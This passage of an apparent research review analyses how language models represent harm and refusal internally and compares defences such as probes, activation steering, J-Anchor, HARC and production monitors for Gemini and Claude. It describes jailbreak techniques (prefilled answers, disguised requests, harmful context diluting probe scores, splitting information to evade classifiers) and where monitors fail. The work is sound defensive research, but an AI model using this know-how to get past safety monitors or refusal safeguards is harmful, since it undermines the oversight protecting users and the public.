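| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2.2% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 4.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20.4% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with the refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 90.4% | 0.0% |

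The harmless prompts make this a harder test than comparing harmful requests with everyday instructions, because a model cannot score well just by reacting to alarming words. Five of the six models still clearly separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

Prosvirnin and colleagues conclude that removing the refusal direction largely erases the model's internal distinction between dangerous and safe requests. Their word list cannot establish this, because it mixes words about refusal with words about risk. Removing the direction should make refusal words rarer in the lens whether or not the model still represents danger. They also took their reading at the last formatting token, which Zhao and colleagues found mainly tracks refusal. Counting the two kinds of word separately, and also at the end of the request, would show which signal disappeared.

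The researchers also argue that recognition and behaviour can diverge, citing the model with extra safety training. It had a high SafetyAUC but apparently gave harmful answers to a third of the requests. Part of this gap comes from the grading. The model opened its answers by saying the request was illegal and then suggested an alternative. The refusal detector did not count these answers as refusals, and the grader tended to score them as harmful.

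Qwen3-1.7B is a better example, but its overall AUC does not show that it recognised danger in the requests it answered. It gave harmful answers to about a fifth of the requests, and the danger signal may have been low for those same requests. To check, the researchers would need to compare the scores of answered and refused requests, as Kwon did.

Compressing the models' weights to 4 bits changed SafetyAUC and the rate of harmful answers somewhat independently, so a small change in SafetyAUC is a poor guide to a change in behaviour. In the model without a refusal direction, SafetyAUC rose by 0.086, but the model still refused nothing and its harmful answers fell only from 90.4% to 87.5%. In Qwen3-1.7B, SafetyAUC fell by 0.041, while harmful answers also fell slightly, from 20.4% to 18.8%.

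Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, also found a strong signal of harm before the answer begins. Simple probes on middle layers identified harmful prompts with up to 99% accuracy, and the features the probes relied on persisted when the models complied. They describe these features as correlated with harmful prompting, which means only that harmfulness can be read from the model's activations.

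A prefill cannot change the model's internal states at the tokens before it, so an intact harm signal at those tokens shows only that the model recognised the harm before the answer began. To show that the model also recognises the harm while writing, researchers need to measure the signal at the answer's tokens, or find evidence that the model uses the earlier signal when generating them.

### What a probe may be reading

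*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) starts from the question "What if the LLM already knows when a prompt is harmful?" The researchers trained small neural networks on hidden states from Llama-3.1 8B and concluded that these states contain useful safety signals. "Knows" is a stronger claim than that result supports. Such networks can also combine information in ways that the model never does, so part of the judgement may come from them.

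Even a simple probe can be accurate for the wrong reason. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on models from 4 to 72 billion parameters, using one set of harmful prompts and one set of harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same sets, but detected only 0.4% to 43.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, which was not part of the training data.

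A classifier using only counts of words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate on the original sets, almost as accurate as the probes. High accuracy on these sets therefore does not require any understanding of harm.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these rewritten requests as harmless. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned how harmful requests in these datasets are phrased. They also responded to vocabulary, wrongly flagging as harmful 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words.

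The probes could fail in these ways even if the hidden states represent harm clearly. When every harmful example is phrased one way and every harmless example another, a probe can reach full accuracy by detecting the phrasing instead of the harm. More varied training data did not solve the problem for Kwon. Training on several sources of harmful requests helped the probe detect more harmful prompts, but it also raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts wrongly flagged from 12% to 64%.

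A better approach is to train the probe on pairs that differ only in harm, so that phrasing and topic no longer help it.

### Harm beside a competing concept

Attackers often disguise a harmful request, for example by rewording it, encoding it or placing it in a fictional scene. In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argue that models still recognise the harm in such prompts but comply because another concept overrides that recognition. They studied nine kinds of attack on five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

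To find a concept, they randomly paired prompts of two kinds and subtracted one prompt's hidden state at the last token from the other's. They stacked these differences as the rows of a matrix and used singular value decomposition to find the direction that best accounts for them. If most pairs differ in a similar way, this direction is close to the difference in means. Comparing harmful with harmless prompts gave what they call a toxic concept, and comparing disguised with openly harmful prompts gave a jailbreak concept.

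The researchers interpreted each direction by finding the vocabulary words it makes most likely. In Mistral 7B, the direction for the toxic concept, taken from openly harmful requests, promoted words such as "caution" and "warning". The direction for the jailbreak concept, taken from disguised requests, often promoted words of agreement or words related to the disguise, such as "persona" or "decode".

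These words only partly support the claim that the model still recognises harm. When the researchers computed the toxic concept from disguised requests, "caution" was among the top words for only four of the nine attacks. The top words included "decode" for encoded requests and "translate" for translated ones, so in those cases the direction seems to represent the disguise as much as the harm.

Their detector gives somewhat better evidence, because it compares disguised prompts with the toxic concept from openly harmful ones. For a single prompt with hidden state h, the procedure reduces to

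harm score = cos( h − mean(harmless), toxic concept )

The detector flags a prompt if this score and a matching score for the jailbreak concept both exceed their thresholds. Its average accuracy was 95%, so most disguised prompts resembled openly harmful ones in this respect. However, the harmless prompts were undisguised everyday instructions, so a harmless request in the same disguise might also have scored highly.

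The researchers also tested whether the two concepts affect behaviour. When the detector flagged a prompt, they strengthened one concept and weakened the other in the layers where each was clearest:

h′ = h + δ₁ · toxic concept

h′ = h − δ₂ · jailbreak concept

δ₁ is the average gap in projection between harmful and harmless prompts, and δ₂ is the gap between disguised and openly harmful ones. The average attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%, which is causal evidence that the pair of directions influences compliance but does not show how much each one contributes. The toxic concept closely resembles the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, since both separate openly harmful prompts from harmless ones just before the answer. Adding the toxic concept may therefore produce refusal directly instead of making the model more aware of harm.

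### Harmless requests in the same disguise

In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) included the control that the detector lacked. They used a language model to rewrite harmful AdvBench requests as harmless ones, keeping most of the wording and structure, and checked the results with a safety classifier. They then disguised both versions in the same two ways and trained probes on Llama-3 8B's hidden states at the last prompt token.

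The probes distinguished harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly when the requests were undisguised, even though each harmless request closely resembled a harmful one. This is much stronger evidence that harm can be read from the model's activations than a comparison between AdvBench and everyday instructions would be. Some vocabulary still differed, because removing the harm usually means changing a few words.

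With the disguises, accuracy fell to about 80%, so the harm signal was still readable but considerably weaker. The true loss could be smaller, because the researchers trained the probe on only 10% of the examples, and a larger training set might have improved it. For at least one disguise, they also kept only the harmful prompts that had succeeded against the model, which may have selected those with an unusually weak harm signal.

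The researchers next tested how well probes could separate harmful from harmless answers as the model wrote them. They trained a probe for each token position and layer, using answers produced under three kinds of attack. The probes became less accurate as the harmful answer grew longer, even after it reached practical instructions that made the harm more obvious. In the abstract of *Bleeding Pathways*, a later version of the study, the researchers conclude that a model becomes less able to tell harmful outputs from safe ones during generation.

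This partly agrees with Yang and colleagues, who found that the harm signal weakened along a prefill but stayed above its harmless baseline. Even if the signal is weak at the latest token, attention may still be able to retrieve the information from earlier positions.

### Re-inserting the assistant header

*Any-Depth Alignment* tested whether a model still recognises harm partway through an answer by inserting a new assistant header into the text. It took about 22,000 harmless and 11,000 harmful answers, cut them to 500 tokens, and stopped every 25 tokens to compare the hidden state at the last token of the answer so far with the hidden state at a token in the inserted header.

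At the very start of Llama-3.1 8B's answer, harmful and harmless cases overlapped in the hidden states at both the header and the last token of the answer. As the answer grew, the cases separated more clearly at the header but became even harder to tell apart at the last token. The researchers showed this with t-SNE, which compresses hidden states into two dimensions for plotting. Because t-SNE can hide differences that exist in the full states, they also trained linear probes on the full states.

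The header probes were more than 99.5% accurate across several model families. Always guessing "harmless" would have scored 67%, because two-thirds of the answers were harmless. Probes on the last token of the answer were substantially less accurate in every family.

Inserting the token that names the assistant's role usually worked best. Other header tokens also worked well, but a newline was much less effective. Because a newline is also the same token every time, this result helps to rule out the simpler explanation that the header is easier to read only because it never varies.

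The model's behaviour also changed. The researchers started answers with long harmful texts and let the model continue, then repeated the test with a defence in place. In one version, they periodically inserted a header and let the model write up to 20 more tokens on a separate branch. If the branch contained a refusal, the model stopped and gave the refusal. Otherwise, they discarded the branch and the original answer continued. In the other version, they applied a probe to the header and stopped the answer if the probe detected harm.

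The table gives results for Gemma 2 9B after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. The recovery-trained model was trained with Qi and colleagues' method to refuse partway through harmful answers. "Asked to judge" means the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was harmful.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
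| Recovery-trained model | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Asked to judge | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| New header, model continues | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| New header, probe decides | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

These figures measure different things, although the study calls them all refusal rates. The first, second and fourth rows show how often the model wrote a refusal. The third shows how often the model classified the answer as harmful, and the last shows how often a probe did.

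The recovery-trained model still refused about half the time after 500 tokens, although its training covered only 100, so the training partly carried over to longer answers.

The new header also restored refusals in Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from 2025. The model refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening. When the researchers inserted a header, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

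Inserting the header into Gemma's ordinary answers caused refusals in at most 1% of cases on seven standard benchmarks and 6.2% on XSTest. The probe's false-alarm rate was at most 1.8% on the seven benchmarks and 0.4% on XSTest. Asking the model to judge its answer led to more false alarms, including 20.6% on XSTest, but this is still far below its detection rate of 95% to 99%. By the reportable standard, Gemma therefore recognises most of this harm when asked.

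As a defence, the probe reduced the average success rate of four prompt-rewriting attacks on Gemma from more than 50% to 2%. Each check adds about 25 milliseconds, however long the answer is, because the probe reuses the model's existing calculations. But it needs access to the model's hidden states, and some harmful text may reach the user before the next check.

### A fresh judgement or an existing one?

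The researchers conclude that the model has already made a judgement and that the header lets the model express it. Alternatively, the header may cause the model to assess the earlier text for the first time, because it marks the start of an assistant's turn, where safety training has taught the model to decide whether to refuse.

The result shows that the model can identify the harm from its context, but not that it registered the harm while writing. A header token draws on the hidden states of all earlier tokens, so those states must contain enough information to identify the harm. They would contain enough even if they recorded only the words of the answer, because the model's layers could combine the meanings of those words at the header token.

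An appendix to the study gives evidence for a new judgement, at least for refusal. The researchers followed several refusal features in Gemma using a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reproduces part of a model's computation with features that can be examined separately. The features were almost inactive throughout a harmful answer and became active at the inserted header, so the model does not seem to have been suppressing a strong tendency to refuse while it wrote. This evidence comes from one prompt, and the researchers used a transcoder made for the base model, not the chat model.

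Some refusals may also return because the answer was interrupted. When Kwon overwrote the hidden state at the start of an answer, even a harmless average state restored refusal in every case. But inserting a header into harmless answers rarely caused a refusal, so what the model has read must also matter.

The model may be responding to the request instead of the answer. In the tests with long harmful openings, the harmful request was still in the context, and a new header gave the model another chance to refuse it. The probe results suggest the answer contributes something, since the header became easier for the probe to classify as the answer grew. A direct test would follow a harmful request with a harmless answer and then insert the header, or block the header's attention first to the request and then to the answer.

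The probe could also have reached near-perfect accuracy by learning one model's writing style rather than harm. The harmful training answers came from a single GPT model that the researchers had deliberately made to misbehave, while the harmless answers came from other sources. The long harmful openings in the test came from the same GPT model, so near-perfect detection there does not rule this out. The results on rewritten prompts are more convincing because the tested models wrote those harmful answers themselves. Style also does not readily explain why the probe detected harm more accurately at the header than at the last token of the same answer, although the header may collect information about style as well as harm.

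The probe remained accurate in models that had become less likely to refuse. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, inserting the header restored refusal less reliably, but the probe still detected nearly all harmful answers. It also detected about 90% of them in Gemma after the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmful data. They interpret this as a safety judgement that persists even when the model no longer refuses. But a probe that detected the topic or style of the text would also remain accurate, since a model needs to represent both to continue writing.

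Several controls would help to decide between these explanations:

- **Base models.** If a header probe works equally well in a model with no safety training, it is probably reading a general understanding of the text. Harm would still be readable, but the result would not point to a hidden safety judgement.
- **Matched harmless answers.** These should cover the same topic in the same style, and the same model should write them. The method of rewriting requests in *Align in Depth* comes close to this.
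- **Ablation in the answer.** Researchers could remove the harm direction from the answer's tokens and then insert the header. If the header collects an existing harm signal, its reading should weaken. If it works out the harm from the words, the reading should largely survive.

Kwon's base-model test showed that a harmful answer depends on its opening even in a model that never learned to refuse, but it did not measure whether such a model recognises harm while writing it.

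### The evidence by form of context

The answer varies with the form of context and with the token where researchers read the signal. In this table, "causal evidence" means that researchers changed something inside the model or its context and saw refusal or harmful answers change.

| Form of context | Where researchers read harm | Harm signal | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct request | Last token before the answer (Prosvirnin and colleagues) | Intact in five of six models | None |
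| Disguised request | Last token of the prompt (*Align in Depth*, *JBShield*) | Weakened but readable | Partial: steering two concepts together reduced harmful answers |
| Prefill | Last token before the answer (Kwon) | Intact, because of the architecture | None from this reading |
| Prefill | Tokens of the prefill and answer (Yang and colleagues) | Weakened but above the harmless baseline | Partial: Kwon restored some refusal by adding the harm direction |
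| Long harmful answer | Last token of the answer (*Any-Depth Alignment*) | Weakened | None |
| Long harmful answer | Re-inserted header (*Any-Depth Alignment*) | Strong, but possibly a new judgement | Partial: the header restored refusal, but nobody changed the harm signal alone |
| Example exchanges | Final token of the prompt (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) | Unclear: the state drifts towards harmless prompts | None for the harm signal |
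| Conversation history | End of the latest user message (Husieva and Alvarez) | Still separates harmful from harmless conversations; strength unclear | None |
| Conversation history | Tokens of the final answer (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Weakened | None for the harm signal |

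## Defences that read or change internal states

A separate monitor can read a harm signal inside the model and stop the answer, even when the model itself does not act on that signal. Other defences try to strengthen a refusal signal that has faded, or retrain the model so that harmful text leads to refusal more reliably. Each approach depends on a different assumption about what goes wrong when prior context suppresses refusal.

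### Monitoring the request

A monitor is a classifier, often a probe, that runs alongside the model and blocks an answer or sends it for a closer check when its score crosses a threshold. It works only if it can still detect harm in the model's internal states. The simplest kind reads the hidden state at the last token before the answer. A prefill cannot affect this reading, because later tokens never change earlier states.

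Kwon tested such a monitor on Qwen2.5-1.5B. It flagged every harmful prompt in the prefill experiment and none of Alpaca's everyday instructions. Kwon points out that this doesn't really test the monitor against the attack, because it receives the same input with or without a prefill. The result only shows how well it separates AdvBench requests from ordinary instructions. Prefills don't affect existing input classifiers such as Llama Guard either, since they also judge the request before any answer exists.

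The monitor is less reliable on unfamiliar phrasing. Its mean score was 0.97 on familiar wording but 0.49 on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, so with a threshold of 0.5 it would miss an unsafe XSTest prompt with the average score, even without a prefill.

The immunity also ends when harmful context comes before the request, because that context can change the request's own hidden states. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that these states drift towards the harmless side as harmful examples accumulate, so a monitor trained on isolated requests could miss a harmful request.

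Running the model a second time on the request alone would remove that influence, but it would also remove information the monitor may need, because whether a question about "the next step" is harmful depends on what came before. Husieva and Alvarez found that removing the history generally made harmful conversations harder to distinguish from harmless ones.

### Probes that read a whole conversation

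In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read every token of the input, including earlier turns, and combine the token scores into one verdict. Google DeepMind used the findings to deploy probes in its Gemini products.

A basic linear probe takes the mean of the token scores:

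score = (1/n) Σ w · hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the hidden state at token j, w is the direction the probe has learned, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens that score 4 each. The request alone has a mean score of 4, but adding 900 harmless tokens that score −1 each lowers the mean to (400 − 900)/1,000 = −0.5. A monitor with a threshold of zero would then miss the request. This dilution happens in the monitor's averaging, even though the model's states at the request still look harmful.

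Kramár and colleagues therefore selected a probe that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. In the example, the highest average is still 4. However, taking the maximum makes false alarms more likely in long texts, because a harmless prompt of a million tokens has nearly a million windows, and one high average is enough to trigger the monitor.

The table shows error rates for four of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers asked to classify the text. Each long prompt combined a request with enough computer code to approach the model's limit of about a million tokens. The harmless conversations were about computer security and resembled the attacks.

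| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe over the whole text | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, highest window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
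| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% |

Changing how the probes combined their scores nearly solved the problem with long prompts, even though the researchers had trained them only on short prompts and conversations. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave similar accuracy but took 22 times the resources.

The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included such attacks. No classifier in the study kept both error rates on conversations below 10%. Some of the misses are due to the threshold, which the researchers chose by counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. The conversations were synthetic, so the rates may differ for real users.

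Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model. They accepted the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low, and sent the uncertain cases, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower estimated error than either classifier alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The uncertainty in these estimates is wide.

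### Monitoring the answer as the model writes it

A monitor that reads only the input can miss harm that first becomes clear in the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system that reads the hidden states of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it generates text. An earlier version used separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer, and attackers evaded it by splitting or disguising harmful information so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful alone. The new system evaluates the answer together with the prompt.

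Training a probe for this task is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. If a conversation begins harmlessly and ends with harmful instructions, every token carries the label "harmful", including those at the start. Ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of harmless openings. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the error at each position t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z/τ)

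Here zₜ is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens, and τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores. If τ is 1 and an exchange labelled harmful scores −4, −4 and 3 at three positions, the last position receives 99.8% of the weight. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In an exchange labelled harmless, the same weighting heavily penalises any position the probe scores as harmful.

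The probe reads all layers at once, and its accuracy fell when the researchers used fewer layers. On about 7,000 attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it detected harmful answers almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes often enough that combining them worked better than using either alone.

In the full system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the separate classifier. The final score combines both:

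final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, in a trial to measure its behaviour before full use. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. It needed about one-fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that read every exchange.

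People paid to break the system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. Nobody found a method that got the system to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The earlier version had 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The new rate is lower, but it is very uncertain because it is based on a single vulnerability.

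These results show that a probe can still detect harm in a large commercial model's internal states during generation, at least in the areas the probe covers. They do not establish that the model itself recognises the harm. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifier did, so it may respond partly to topic. The comparison of probes used exchanges cut to 20,000 tokens, far shorter than the long prompts in the Gemini study.

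*Any-Depth Alignment* monitors an answer differently, by inserting a fresh assistant header and probing the hidden state there, whereas Anthropic's probe uses the states that the model already produces while writing.

### How J-Anchor restores refusal

If refusal has faded along a prefill, a defence can try to restore it. Yang and colleagues designed J-Anchor to do this by changing hidden states without changing the model's weights. It uses the state before the prefill as a reference and corrects later states that fall too far below it.

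To measure refusal, J-Anchor starts from the Jacobian-lens directions that make refusal words more likely. Many of these overlap, so Yang and colleagues reduce them to a smaller set of perpendicular directions that keeps at least 90% of their combined strength. They measure harm with a single direction. All scores are in standard deviations above the average for harmless inputs at the same kind of position.

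The reference reading comes from the token in the assistant header that names the assistant's role. J-Anchor then decides whether to intervene. In each of three layers, it takes the larger of the main refusal score and the harm score, and averages the results:

g = average of max(z_refusal, z_harm)

The defence intervenes only when g, the larger of the refusal and harm scores, exceeds 0.75. A request with a weak refusal signal can therefore still trigger it if the harm signal is strong enough.

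Next, J-Anchor sets a target for each refusal direction:

target = ρ × max(z_refusal at the header, z_harm at the header)

The multiplier ρ is 3 for Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 4B and Qwen3-8B, and 2 for Gemma 4 E4B. At each token of the prefill, J-Anchor compares the current refusal score z with the target and adds enough of the refusal direction u to close the gap approximately:

δ = σ × max(target − z, 0)

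h′ = h + ‖h‖ δ u

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, and σ converts standard deviations back into cosine units. J-Anchor adds a correction for each refusal direction when there are several.

For example, suppose a request has a refusal score of 1.5 and a harm score of 2 at the header. With ρ = 3, the target is 6. If the refusal score has fallen to 0.5 at some point in the prefill and σ is 0.02, then δ is 0.02 × (6 − 0.5) = 0.11, so J-Anchor adds a vector 11% as long as the hidden state. J-Anchor does not correct a token that already scores 6 or more.

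Once the model starts writing freely, J-Anchor intervenes only if the refusal score falls below its value at the header, which is 1.5 in the example. It would make no correction at a score of 2, but at a score of 1 it would push the score back towards 6. The defence can therefore stop correcting when the model has begun to refuse and resume if the score drops again.

The target in this example is four times the original refusal score, so the method raises refusal well above its starting level, though Yang and colleagues describe it as restoring the refusal that the prefill removed. Its success therefore doesn't show that restoring the original score would be enough.

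### How well restoration works

J-Anchor reduced the attack success rate on Llama-3.1 8B from 65.2% to 1.0% with a short prefill and from 90.4% to 0.3% with 500 forced tokens. These tests used StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The table compares J-Anchor with other defences and shows how often each made the model refuse harmless XSTest prompts.

| Defence | Success, short prefill | Success, 500-token prefill | Harmless prompts refused |
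|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 90.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed refusal steering | 42.8% | 87.5% | 60.8% |
| Conditional steering (CAST) | 53.4% | 86.9% | 6.8% |
| Learned steering (AlphaSteer) | 20.5% | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| New header, model continues | 1.0% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| New header, probe decides | 0.3% | 0.3% | 8.4% |
| J-Anchor | 1.0% | 0.3% | 7.6% |

Fixed steering adds the same refusal vector at the same strength to every prompt. It stopped few attacks, caused the most over-refusal, and cut Llama's score on school mathematics from 84% to 4%. CAST adds a refusal vector only when the prompt's hidden state resembles those of harmful prompts. AlphaSteer learns a correction that depends on the input and is meant to leave harmless inputs almost unchanged. Both avoided most of the over-refusal, but neither protected much against the long prefill.

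The comparison may favour J-Anchor somewhat, because Yang and colleagues chose its strength separately for each model but transferred some settings for CAST and AlphaSteer from other models. When they tested the version that re-inserts a header and lets the model continue, they also counted a broader list of phrases as refusals for harmless prompts than for harmful ones.

The estimates of over-refusal depend heavily on the judge. Based on the main classifier's labels, Gemma 4 refused 60.4% of harmless XSTest prompts with the header probe and 16.0% with J-Anchor. Based on labels from a second judge, the language model DeepSeek-Flash, these figures were 12.8% and 15.6%. The second judge's labels also showed slightly fewer XSTest refusals with the header probe than with J-Anchor in all four models. J-Anchor still blocked more attacks on Gemma, but it is uncertain whether it causes less over-refusal.

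Yang and colleagues applied the same correction rule along random directions to test whether the refusal directions mattered. They also tried an ordinary difference-in-means direction. The figures below are attack success rates on StrongREJECT, first for the short prefill and then for the 500-token prefill.

| Model | No correction | Random directions | Difference in means | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
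| Llama-3.1 | 65.2%, 90.4% | 49.5%, 80.5% | 1.3%, 4.5% | 1.0%, 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 | 82.7%, 92.3% | 0.3%, 0.3% | 0.0%, 1.6% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 77.3%, 91.7% | 45.4%, 59.1% | 1.0%, 3.2% | 0.3%, 0.0% |
| Qwen3 | 67.7%, 90.7% | 34.5%, 53.0% | 4.8%, 17.9% | 3.8%, 11.5% |

Refusal directions worked much better than random ones in three models but only about as well in Gemma 4, so J-Anchor's success in Gemma 4 is not evidence that it restored a specific refusal signal. The correction may have disrupted the harmful continuation, as overwriting hidden states did in Kwon's tests. The attack success rate does not distinguish between these explanations, because it counts harmful answers and would also fall if the text became incoherent.

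The difference-in-means direction did nearly as well as the Jacobian lens, particularly against short prefills. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the feedback rule, which sets when to correct a state and by how much. The comparison somewhat favoured the simpler direction, because Yang and colleagues chose its settings using results on the same attacks.

J-Anchor also shares a weakness with monitors that read the request. Example exchanges or earlier conversation can change its reference reading at the header, although a prefill cannot. If that context lowers both the harm and refusal scores, the gate may stay closed, or the target may be too low. Yang and colleagues tested only prefills, so their results do not show how often this would happen.

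Other methods meant to strengthen refusal change attention heads, limit drift from the assistant persona, or add an example of refusal to the prompt. They target different causes, so a method that works against one form of prior context may not work against another.

### Why steering everywhere causes over-refusal

Kwon varied which tokens were steered while keeping the direction, layer, strength and answer prefill the same. Adding the harm direction only at the answer's tokens, including the prefill, restored refusal for 48% of harmful prompts and caused it for 12% of harmless ones. Adding it at every token raised these figures to 58% and 40%.

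Steering everywhere therefore gained 10 percentage points on harmful prompts but lost 28 on harmless ones. Kwon attributes this to a change in how the model represents the request. Adding a harm direction to the tokens of a harmless request moves their states towards those of harmful requests, and later layers can process the added signal as if it came from the request itself. Steering only the answer leaves the request's states intact, so the model can still use them to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

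The trade-off remains when steering is restricted to the answer. When Kwon raised the strength from 1 to 1.5, steering the answer alone restored 74% of refusals of harmful prompts, but refusals of harmless prompts rose to 28%. At a strength of 2, the text broke down. In a separate search over layers and strengths with steering at every token, the best setting restored 83% of refusals of harmful prompts but made the model refuse 40% of harmless ones.

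J-Anchor partly avoids this drawback by leaving the request's tokens unchanged and using its gate to skip requests that seem harmless. Its advantage over fixed steering therefore comes from where and when it intervenes, as well as from the direction it adds.

### Retraining the model's response to harm

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breakers in 2024. The method retrains a model until its hidden states for harmful text are perpendicular to those the original model would produce. In two dimensions, a state of (3, 0) might become (0, 3). Later layers then no longer receive the pattern they would have used to continue the harmful answer. This blocks that way of producing the answer even if recognising harm only weakly triggers refusal.

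Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to strengthen that link in *HARC*. They first measured harm and refusal signals in Llama-3.1 8B during three kinds of attack. Before the model answered, prompts that assigned it a persona left the harm signal high but the refusal signal low. Reworded requests had the opposite pattern, and requests disguised as code were low on both. Once the model began to answer, the harm signal was strong for persona prompts and reworded requests, and moderate for requests disguised as code.

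Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it, even if it did not recognise the request as harmful. Their measurement does not fully support this conclusion. They computed the answer's harm direction by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, so the direction may only track what the text is about. They also measured each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes a strong result more likely.

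Because harm may become readable only in the answer, HARC trains the model at both stages. Before the answer, it measures c_harm, the cosine with the harm direction at the last token of the request, and c_refuse, the cosine with the refusal direction at the last formatting token. For a harmful request, the training minimises

loss = max(0, m − c_harm) + max(0, m − c_refuse)

The margin m is the level that both signals should reach. If m is 0.5, c_harm is 0.6 and c_refuse is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.4, so training pushes up only the refusal signal. For a harmless request, it pushes down any signal above zero:

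loss = max(0, c_harm) + max(0, c_refuse)

HARC applies the same formulas to the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the answer, using directions computed from answers. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keeps the model's token probabilities on harmless requests close to those of the original model. The researchers periodically recompute the directions as the model changes.

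Each part of the formula depends on only one of the two signals, so training can raise both without making refusal depend on harm. Chua and colleagues say that the two become linked indirectly as training proceeds. After training, the harm and refusal directions were more similar in the targeted layers, but this does not prove that one signal influences the other. A better test would weaken the harm signal in the trained model and check whether refusal falls further than it did before training.

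The results still show a useful change in behaviour. The table gives the average success rate of four attacks on JailbreakBench requests, then the share of harmless XSTest prompts each model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1 8B: attacks, over-refusal | Qwen2.5 7B: attacks, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0%, 10.9% | 63.2%, 9.1% |
| Ordinary training on refusals | 15.7%, 23.9% | 25.7%, 33.9% |
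| Circuit breakers | 12.0%, 11.3% | 50.9%, 5.7% |
| RepBend | 7.8%, 87.8% | 1.9%, 100.0% |
| HARC | 9.2%, 3.5% | 13.3%, 2.6% |

RepBend, another method that retrains internal states, blocked more attacks than HARC but made the models refuse almost everything. Circuit breakers worked well in Llama but prevented few attacks in Qwen. Even in Llama, the protection may not extend to attacks that escalate gradually over a conversation, since Crescendo still succeeded more than half the time against the hardened model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested.

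HARC and ordinary refusal training used the same examples, which makes their comparison more informative. HARC's extra terms reduced both successful attacks and over-refusal, but it is unclear which terms caused these reductions, because ordinary training also lacked the term that keeps behaviour on harmless requests close to the original. Training on only the request or only the answer reduced successful attacks about as well as training on both. The main benefit of using both was less over-refusal.

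HARC had limited effect on requests disguised as code. Their success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. These requests produced little harm or refusal signal in the original models, and Chua and colleagues argue that HARC can amplify a weak signal but can do almost nothing when the signal is absent. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, their success rate fell further, from 68.8% to 24.2%, while the other three attacks almost never succeeded.

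None of the four attacks in the main tests used a prefill or a long series of compliant examples. HARC's training on the answer might help against prefills, and its training on the request might make the harm signal harder for earlier context to suppress, but the experiments do not test either. Anyone who can change the model's weights can also easily reverse the training, since about 160 harmful examples were enough to break it.

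Attackers who adapt to defences of this kind remain a largely unsolved problem, as Kramár and colleagues acknowledge for their own probes.

### Limits on prefilled answers

A provider can prevent prefill attacks made through its own service by rejecting requests that contain the start of an answer. An older Anthropic documentation page, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended prefilling to enforce output formats and keep role-play characters consistent.

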